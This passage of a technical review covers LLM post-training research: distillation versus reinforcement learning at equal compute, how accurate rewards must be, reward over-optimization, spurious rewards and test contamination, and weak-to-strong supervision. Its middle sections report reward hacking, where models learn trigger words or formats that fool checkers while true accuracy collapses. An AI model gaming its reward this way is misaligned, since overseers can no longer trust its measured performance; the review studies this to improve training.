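Giving each method the same number of attempts wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since an attempt by GPT-4 takes much more compute than one by a small model. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared a weak model with a strong one using the same amount of compute for sampling. The weak model made many more attempts, which solved more of the problems and in more varied ways, and students trained on them consistently did better than students trained on the strong model's attempts. ENVISIONS may therefore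 have used its compute well, but Xu and colleagues didn't give the methods they compared equal compute.

ENVISIONS and SFT + DPO learn from the same environment, so the four-point gap between them isn't evidence that one kind of supervision is better than another. It may not even be evidence that ENVISIONS has the better loss, because SFT + DPO continued from the previous round's model, whereas ENVISIONS restarted from the original one. Without those restarts, ENVISIONS averaged 53.3%, slightly below SFT + DPO's 54.7%.

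Neither of the two methods that the paper classes as reinforced self-training used a separately trained reward model like the one in ReST, so the experiment doesn't show how an environment compares with a good reward model.

Tuning could also change the ranking. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisited four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten plain fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. Better tuning alone raised plain fine-tuning's scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Those experiments used other models and tasks, but the largest gain exceeds ENVISIONS's lead over distillation.

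### Small models that copied a reasoning model

In 2025, two comparisons that used much stronger teachers favoured distillation. In the first, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning.

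The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the second experiment. The Qwen developers started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a teacher's answers, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. The table gives the scores from both experiments in percent. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the two LiveCodeBench columns use different sets of problems.

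| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distillation | 8B, starting point | 8B, plus reinforcement learning | 8B, plus on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
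| GPU hours | – | – | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

DeepSeek's distilled model scored far higher on the AIME than the model trained with reinforcement learning, which reached only 60.0% even when it could answer each problem 64 times and submit its most common answer. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous computation and may still not match distillation. However, the distilled model scored below its teacher's 79.8%, and the computation counted for distillation leaves out the teacher's own reinforcement learning.

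Both versions of the 8-billion-parameter model in the Qwen experiment had already learned from a teacher, so the experiment compares two ways to finish training a distilled model. It doesn't measure how a model would do with reinforcement learning alone.

The Qwen developers also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, since pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. But each test has only 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one problem.

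Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result and estimated that on-policy distillation takes nine to thirty times less compute than training on more teacher-written answers. Distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, counting both teacher and student. The reduction is nine times if the alternative counts only the compute for training the student, and thirty times if it also counts generating the answers. Thinking Machines did not run reinforcement learning for this comparison. It used the Qwen figure of 17,920 GPU hours and estimated that this was about the compute needed to train on 2 million teacher-written answers.

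### The same comparison at equal computation

A comparison published in November 2026 came out the other way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, plotted scores against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a student with N_s parameters and a teacher with N_t, they counted the operations per generated token as

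GRPO: 10 × N_s

on-policy distillation: 10 × N_s + 2 × N_t

The student uses 2 × N_s operations to generate each token, 2 × N_s to recompute its probability and 6 × N_s to learn from it, where N_s is its parameter count. Distillation adds one forward pass through the teacher. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this raises the computation per token to about 1.5 times as much with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and nearly five times as much with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

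GRPO generally reached higher scores for the same amount of computation. A 4-billion-parameter student trained with GRPO scored 46.4% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 after 0.6 exaFLOPs, or 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The same student peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 exaFLOPs with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and at 28.7% after 68.7 exaFLOPs with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

Liu and colleagues then looked for conditions that would favour distillation. They sorted mathematics problems into eight groups by how often the 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved them in 32 attempts, and trained on each group separately. In one group, the student had failed all 32 times and the teacher had succeeded more than 60% of the time. GRPO should have had very little to learn from, but the student trained with it still beat every distilled student on new problems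 from that group. The original student could probably solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model with a 2% chance of success fails 32 times in a row about half the time.

The results were more mixed on competition problems from outside the collection. Distillation reached a higher peak than GRPO in three of the eight groups, all ones where the teacher did badly. The distilled students finished between 15% and 18% whichever group they had trained on, while GRPO's results ranged from 11.9% to 20.5%. The distilled students had apparently learned something from the teacher that didn't depend on the training problems.

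Using the same settings for both methods also handicaps distillation, because a teacher can score a single answer, while GRPO needs several answers to each question to compare. The main experiments used eight for both methods. When Liu and colleagues used only one answer per question for distillation, it beat GRPO in mathematics at equal computation, but it had no advantage in programming or when they trained on several subjects together.

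Part of the problem was that the distilled students wrote longer and longer answers until they reached the length limit, so every training step took more computation. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) reports the same growth in length when teacher and student differ widely, along with an early collapse in reward. In that paper, GRPO using only rewards did better. But in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a student trained with a mixture of distillation and reinforcement learning picked up its teacher's more concise reasoning. After the initial stage, its training steps took less time than those of ordinary reinforcement learning, despite the larger teacher.

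*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) found that distillation gave better benchmark results than GRPO for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Both methods ran for the same number of training iterations, but they did not necessarily use the same amount of computation. Plain distillation made little progress on the programming problems used in training, however, and GRPO had the highest pass@10 on HumanEval.

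### Imitation followed by practice

Developers can combine methods. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model demonstrate web tasks to an 8-billion-parameter one. They switched the student to GRPO at different points and ran 1,370 training configurations. Their compute figures include the teacher's computation, even for failed demonstrations that they discarded.

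Imitation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone on two sets of web tasks. On one of them, MiniWoB++, which Xu and colleagues also used, the combination matched the best result of pure imitation with 55% of the computation. It worked best to switch to reinforcement learning early, but not right at the start. A few demonstrations may be enough to give GRPO the occasional successes it needs to learn.

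*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a teacher's solutions as hints. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, began with part of a solution in its prompt and earned rewards for finishing it. The hint was then shortened until the student had to solve the problem alone. This raised the student's average score by 10.5 points, while fine-tuning on the same solutions raised it by 3.0. The training set had only 128 problems with one solution each, and fine-tuning mostly led the student to memorise those solutions, so the gap might be smaller with a larger set.

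### Why the results differ

The teachers differed greatly in how much their students could learn from them. DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so its student could copy ways of reasoning that would have taken enormous computation to discover. On Xu and colleagues' logic tasks, the student barely improved by copying GPT-4 or Claude-2.

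As Lu and Liu also found, though, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining experiments in which improving the teacher helped a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made the student worse. Mistral found something similar while developing its *Ministral 3* (2026) models. In pretraining, the weaker of two teachers produced the better student, but after pretraining, the students benefited from a more capable teacher.

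The teacher also has to be similar enough to the student. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the student's 16 most likely tokens were also among the teacher's top 16. Students that started with more overlap generally came closer to their teacher's score. However, every student in this analysis was the same 4-billion-parameter model, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

Closeness alone doesn't explain the conflict with the Qwen result. Liu and colleagues also tried a student that had first trained on written reasoning, with a teacher known for generating that kind of data, and GRPO still did better. The scale of training may matter more. Thinking Machines used about 166 exaFLOPs to take a student from 60% to 70% on the AIME, while one of Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs used 10.1 exaFLOPs to reach 33.9% on their mix of competition problems. Rewards may need less compute than a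 good teacher for the first gains and more for later ones, but these experiments don't test that directly. The studies also measure compute differently. The Qwen developers counted GPU hours, and Thinking Machines points out that counting operations makes a teacher's scoring look more demanding than it is in practice, because scoring can run efficiently in parallel.

Student size matters because a model has to produce a successful solution before reinforcement learning can reinforce it. DeepSeek's method brought its 671-billion-parameter model to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME but a 32-billion-parameter model to only 47.0%. A small model can learn from a teacher's solution to a problem it would almost never solve by itself.

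The compute needed to train the teacher may hardly matter to a developer who only wants to catch up. In the Qwen experiment, distillation saved about 16,000 GPU hours. If a teacher took 100,000 GPU hours to train and distilling each student saved the same amount as in that experiment, the total savings would exceed the teacher's training time by the seventh student. A developer who downloads a free teacher saves compute from the first student.

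A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no stronger teacher and must create one. Liu and colleagues tested using a copy of the student that had already trained with GRPO as the teacher. The original model matched this teacher's 33.9% after 0.2 exaFLOPs of distillation, a fiftieth of what GRPO had used. But the developer has to run GRPO first, which already produces the better model.

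The method becomes useful when there are several such teachers. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model with GRPO on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into the original model. It matched both specialists, and the distillation added only 5.2% to the computation used to train them. Even counting the specialists' training, the whole process took 42% less computation than GRPO on both subjects together took to reach its best score, which was lower. With four subjects, the saving was 31.6%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the four specialists with one outside model that was stronger overall, the student's score fell to zero in all four subjects. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two leading open models of 2026, also combine specialists through distillation.

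## How accurate must the reward be?

A reward that is often wrong can still improve a model, as long as the model already succeeds fairly often and can't learn to cause the errors. Most methods that work without a stronger teacher depend on some kind of checker, so these two conditions limit how much those methods can improve a model.

### The same checker on easy and hard problems

Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and also 10% of wrong ones. If a model solves 20% of problems, 100 attempts give 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. The checker passes the 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so the training set is 71% correct. If the model solves only 1% of problems, the checker passes one correct answer and about ten wrong ones, and the training set is 9% correct. In general,

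share correct = t × s / ( t × s + f × (1 − s) )

where s is the model's success rate, t is the share of correct answers that pass, and f is the share of wrong answers that pass. For a training set that is 90% correct at a 1% success rate, the checker could pass only about 0.1% of wrong answers.

The same checker is therefore useful on easy problems and usually harmful on hard ones. In theory, even the second training set could help. A model that learned the whole filtered distribution would go from 1% correct to 9% in one round and to about 50% in the next. But real models learn from a few samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 32 attempts, there is a 72% chance that none is correct, while about three wrong answers pass the checker on average, so on most such problems the model trains only on wrong answers.

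In reinforcement learning, what matters is how much more reward correct answers get than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, express this as

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If the errors are random, the model learns more slowly as J falls towards 0, learns nothing at 0, and gets worse below 0. The checker in the example has a J of 0.9 on both easy and hard problems, but on hard problems the model needs many more attempts before the rare correct answers stand out from the wrong ones that passed by chance.

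The table applies both formulas to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The first two rows come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the third comes from tests with artificially corrupted answers.

| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | J | Training set correct, at 20% success | Training set correct, at 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares final answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
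| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 38% | 2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 88% | 23% |

The judge and the reward model have similar values of J, but the reward model would produce a much cleaner training set. For filtering, it is usually better to reject good answers than to accept bad ones.

Rules aren't always this reliable. One rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. On general science questions, rules recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers, often missing the others because the wording or notation differed. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong answers. An automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

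### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

Reward errors are much more dangerous when they depend on what the model writes. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi describe, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it didn't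 earn enough reward.

Training can make such a seemingly negligible error frequent. If the model initially uses the trigger in one answer out of 1,000, the checker is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Each of those answers earns a reward, so the model uses the trigger more often and the error rate rises. In another experiment, a language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and after training 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With a different judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

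### When the score rises and quality falls

Learned reward models have many such weaknesses, and developers rarely know them in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which true quality falls as the reward model's score rises.

People can't judge every output produced during optimization, so the standard experiment for measuring this replaces them with a large "gold" reward model, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. Researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's preferences. They then optimize a language model against the proxy and use the gold model to track how the supposed true quality changes.

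*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced this experiment and fitted curves to the results. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at d = 2, then returns to 0 at d = 4. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. With reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d, and the score again rises and then falls. A larger reward model or more preference data delays the decline.

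Selecting answers for high scores also selects for scoring errors in their favour. If those errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if some bad answers score higher than good ones, as the empty answers did. *Revisiting scaling laws* notes that the same rise and fall occurs when a developer trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

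Recent experiments with other kinds of scorer have found the same divergence:

- A reward model trained to judge individual reasoning steps reduced a small model's GSM8K score from 71.1% to 31.2% when researchers used it to reward whole answers.
- With a fine-tuned language model as the judge, the reward rose away from true accuracy at around step 450.
- A fixed program for checking logic puzzles tested only the predicted labels. Models began listing labels without finding the rule behind them, and from about step 250 their true performance stopped improving while the reward kept rising.
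- On medical questions, a weak judge scored answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that it newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers all four. A developer could stop training when quality peaks, but finding that point requires a measure of quality more reliable than the reward. Using a trusted checker occasionally helps only partly. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using one on every tenth step made a permanent stall temporary, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

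### Why some models learn from poor supervision

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* investigates why the same poor reward helps one model and not another. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Some of the Qwen2.5 models were versions specialised in mathematics. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

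The researchers weakened the supervision in three ways, first by reducing the number of questions. The specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on eight mathematics questions, and its reward kept rising for about 300 steps. By then it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 and 10.5 points on a set of hard science questions. A copy trained on 2,048 questions was no better on mathematics at the same step. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. The Llama models needed at least 512 questions to improve meaningfully on new ones.

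Next, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well as when every answer was correct. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced, but the Llama models got worse results when 50% or more were replaced, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same no matter how many answers were wrong, which suggests that it learned wrong answers as easily as correct ones.

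The true error rates may be somewhat lower than these figures. Gupta and Joshi report that when another team built wrong answers in a similar way, 16.4% were actually correct. That team also found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, so tolerance of 70% wrong answers isn't a general rule.

In the third setting, the researchers replaced the answer key with rewards computed from the model's own outputs, which mostly failed over long training.

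The researchers think the models that fail do so because they reach correct answers through reasoning that doesn't support them. They call reasoning faithful if it is consistent with the final answer and is enough to justify it. OpenAI's o3 language model judged the faithfulness of 16 responses to each of eight questions. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's had faithful reasoning. Llama's responses were also more varied, so a lack of variety can't explain its failure.

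Faithfulness separated the models less clearly in the other two subjects. In science, nearly all the models had high rates of faithful responses, and on graph puzzles Llama's rate was about the same as Qwen's. In all three subjects, the better learners gave more varied faithful responses. Eight questions are a small sample, though, and the researchers checked the judge against other models on a few dozen responses at most.

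They then tested whether better preparation could help Llama-3.2-3B learn from weak supervision. They pretrained one copy of the model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They fine-tuned each copy in two ways, either on 43,500 problems with full reasoning traces or on the same problems with only the final solutions. They then trained each of the four resulting models with the same three kinds of weak supervision as before, using eight questions, 70% wrong answers, or majority voting.

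With eight questions or majority voting, only the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved substantially. With 70% wrong answers, fine-tuning on traces was not enough without further pretraining. Combining the two gave the best results in every setting and the most faithful reasoning. Further pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions alone gave modest gains, and only with 70% wrong answers.

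This shows that preparation can change how a model responds to weak rewards, but the preparation itself used a stronger teacher and an answer key. The reasoning traces came from OpenThoughts-114K, a collection written mostly by DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers kept only traces with correct final answers.

### Rewards that carry no information

In the most surprising experiments, the reward had nothing to do with correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

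| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on rewarding correct answers instead of rewarding answers at random. Spurious rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and often made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the models' training data. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

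Shao and colleagues found that training had changed how the model worked. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, even though it couldn't run any, and these answers were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised that share above 90%. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models.

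But random rewards raise the probability of code as often as they lower it, so something else must make code more common. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 1, so clipping never blocks increases. It does block further decreases once the probability falls below 0.68, so habits that are already strong tend to get stronger.

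Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping varied widely between random seeds, so a few runs aren't enough to decide who is right.

### Had the model seen the test?

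Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. It completed no problems from LiveMathBench, a newer test.

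Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen assigned increasing probability to the MATH-500 answers but decreasing probability to the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo assigned decreasing probability to both. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in its middle layers. However, they classed questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes what they set out to show.

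Contamination can't explain every case. Chen, Li and colleagues found that random rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. That model may also have been trained on the test questions, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was probably contaminated too, didn't gain similarly. The researchers argue that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their wrong answers get rewarded by chance. This explains why a strong model might lose less, but not why it would improve.

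*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. The study trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in the model's development and tested them on newly generated word problems. For the version saved at the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. For a slightly later version, saved after training on more selective data had begun, random rewards added 26.8 points.

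The eight runs behind this average varied widely by chance. Four reached between 59% and 78%, while the others gained little or nothing. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. A developer would need correct answers to identify the successful runs.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since the model had no problem to solve in either case, training must have made it better at using abilities that the instruction brought out. The exact mechanism is still unknown.

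### Gains on a single model family

These results matter for any method tested only on Qwen models. If a new reward adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, it has done no better than rewarding answers at random. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods, one that uses majority votes and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but often did nothing for other model families.

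A gain on Qwen can still be real. In DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, the trained model far outscored Qwen's own fine-tuned version on the 2025 AIME, held months after the base model's release. But Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorised tests in Qwen3, so results on newer Qwen models need the same care. A convincing test would use problems written after the model's release, include a second model family, and compare the new reward with random rewards over several runs.

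## Can a model learn from labels made by a weaker one?

A student model trained on a weaker model's labels can become better at the task than the weaker model, provided it already knows more about the task than the labels show. Like many of the rewards discussed so far, the labels are faulty. A weak model tends to get the same kinds of question wrong, so the student could learn those errors as a pattern. How far the student surpasses its supervisor depends on how many of these errors it learns.

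### The original experiment

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested this with base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, the researchers took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on questions with true labels. This model became the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled a separate set of questions. On yes-or-no questions, each label was a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes".
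3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels, to serve as the ceiling.

The PGR is the share of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closed. The tasks included 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The models also looked for the best next move in chess puzzles and, for reward modelling, predicted which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

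| Task | PGR after ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with the weakest supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to 0.4 or more when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
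| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the responses, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. PGR rose with the size of the student on language questions but fell in chess. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model had done before fine-tuning, a drop that PGR doesn't measure.

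In chess, several small steps in model size worked better than one large step. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one. This made little difference on language questions and none in reward modelling, where PGR didn't fall as the gap between the models grew.

### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss rewards the student for being sure of its own answers, including those that contradict the labels. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability for "yes" and w the supervisor's. The loss is

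L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

where h is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification:

CE(f, q) = −q × log f − (1 − q) × log(1 − f)

This is lowest when f equals the target q. The two terms are therefore equivalent to one term with the target (1 − α) × w + α × h. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. The threshold is 0.5, so h is 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

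Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to its full value over the first fifth of training, which gave the student time to learn what the task was from the labels. The full value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The method depends on the student's own answers being good, because it strengthens wrong answers as well as right ones. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training.

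It also uses outside information about the balance of the data. The researchers had balanced the data in advance, so they chose t to make exactly half of the answers in each batch count as "yes". This usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. If the balance is unknown, they suggest estimating it from the supervisor's labels.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 sets of questions. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of these. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor, so the basic effect also occurs in models other than OpenAI's. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence of a typical benefit. EleutherAI estimated that the original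 experiment also found little benefit from it for models this close in size.

EleutherAI tried several other changes, mostly without success. In one, the trained student relabelled its training questions, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. In another, the researchers dropped the 10% of questions whose weak labels conflicted most with a simple classifier built on the strong model's internal activity. Neither gave a consistent improvement. *Trust Functions* (2026) also treats the problem as learning which weak labels to believe, and describes a persistent gap in earlier work between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true ones.

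### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

Suppose a supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The student agrees with it on 54 of those 60 and repeats 24 of its 40 mistakes. The student is then right on those 54 questions and on the 16 where it didn't repeat the supervisor's mistake, for a total of 70. They agree on 54 + 24 = 78 questions, whereas a student that was always right would agree with the supervisor on only 60.

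Burns and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Students often agreed with their supervisor at a rate well above the supervisor's accuracy, so they were copying some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. In a handful of settings with the confidence loss, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so the student matched the truth better than it matched the labels it had trained on.

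EleutherAI's explanation is that two rules compete during training. "Answer as the supervisor would" fits the labels better than "answer correctly". But a pretrained model may already have the concepts it needs to answer correctly, while the supervisor's particular confusions are unfamiliar and take longer to learn. If training is limited, the model can therefore learn to answer correctly before it learns those confusions.

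More training removes this advantage. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that the best solution for this kind of training is the weak model itself, or a target derived from it. With unlimited data, the student would copy its supervisor perfectly and the PGR would be 0. In the original experiment, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. On language questions, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. Finding that moment required true labels, and using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR about 0.1 lower than stopping at the best moment. Zhong and colleagues found a similar overshoot in agents, where the student passed its teacher and then fell back towards it.

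### How much is disagreement worth?

If the student's advantage comes from errors it doesn't copy, its disagreement with the supervisor should indicate how much it has gained. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The errors are average squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels.

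For example, suppose a one-kilogram bag of apples costs 2 and a two-kilogram bag costs 4. The supervisor ignores weight and labels both bags 5. The student learned in pretraining that price is proportional to weight, so it only has to learn the price per kilogram. The price per kilogram that best fits the labels is 3, so the student predicts 3 for the first bag and 6 for the second.

| | 1 kg | 2 kg | Average squared error |
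|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 5 | 5 | (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 |
| Student | 3 | 6 | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 |

The misfit is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, and the student's error is exactly 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. This is half the teacher's error, although the student was trained without any true prices.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the supervisor but a good deal about the student:

- The student can choose only from a convex set of rules, meaning that any blend of two rules in the set is also in it. Prices per kilogram qualify, since halfway between 2 and 4 per kilogram is 3. So does a neural network if the developer trains only its last, linear layer.
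- The true rule is in this set.
- The student finds the rule in the set that best fits the supervisor's labels over the whole range of questions.

The proof is geometric. Each complete list of predictions is a point in space, and the average squared difference between two lists is the squared distance between their points. Training moves the student to the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student couldn't have been at the nearest point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

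A student that can reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly has a misfit of 0 and no guaranteed gain. Disagreeing with the supervisor also doesn't help if the student can't represent the truth. If every bag really cost 5, the supervisor would be perfect, but the same student would still predict 3 and 6. The misfit of 2.5 would then measure how much worse the student was than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the strong and weak models in simulations.

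They also tested the result on real data, with eight small models each supervising a larger one in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The supervisor for which the theorem gives the lowest limit on the student's error did produce the student with the lowest error. But that student's error was 1.07, above its limit of 0.90, and all eight students exceeded their limits, by 0.04 to 0.17. A second version of the theorem allows for this by adding terms for limited data and for students that can only approximate the truth. A developer who wanted to choose a supervisor this way would also need some true labels to measure each candidate's error.

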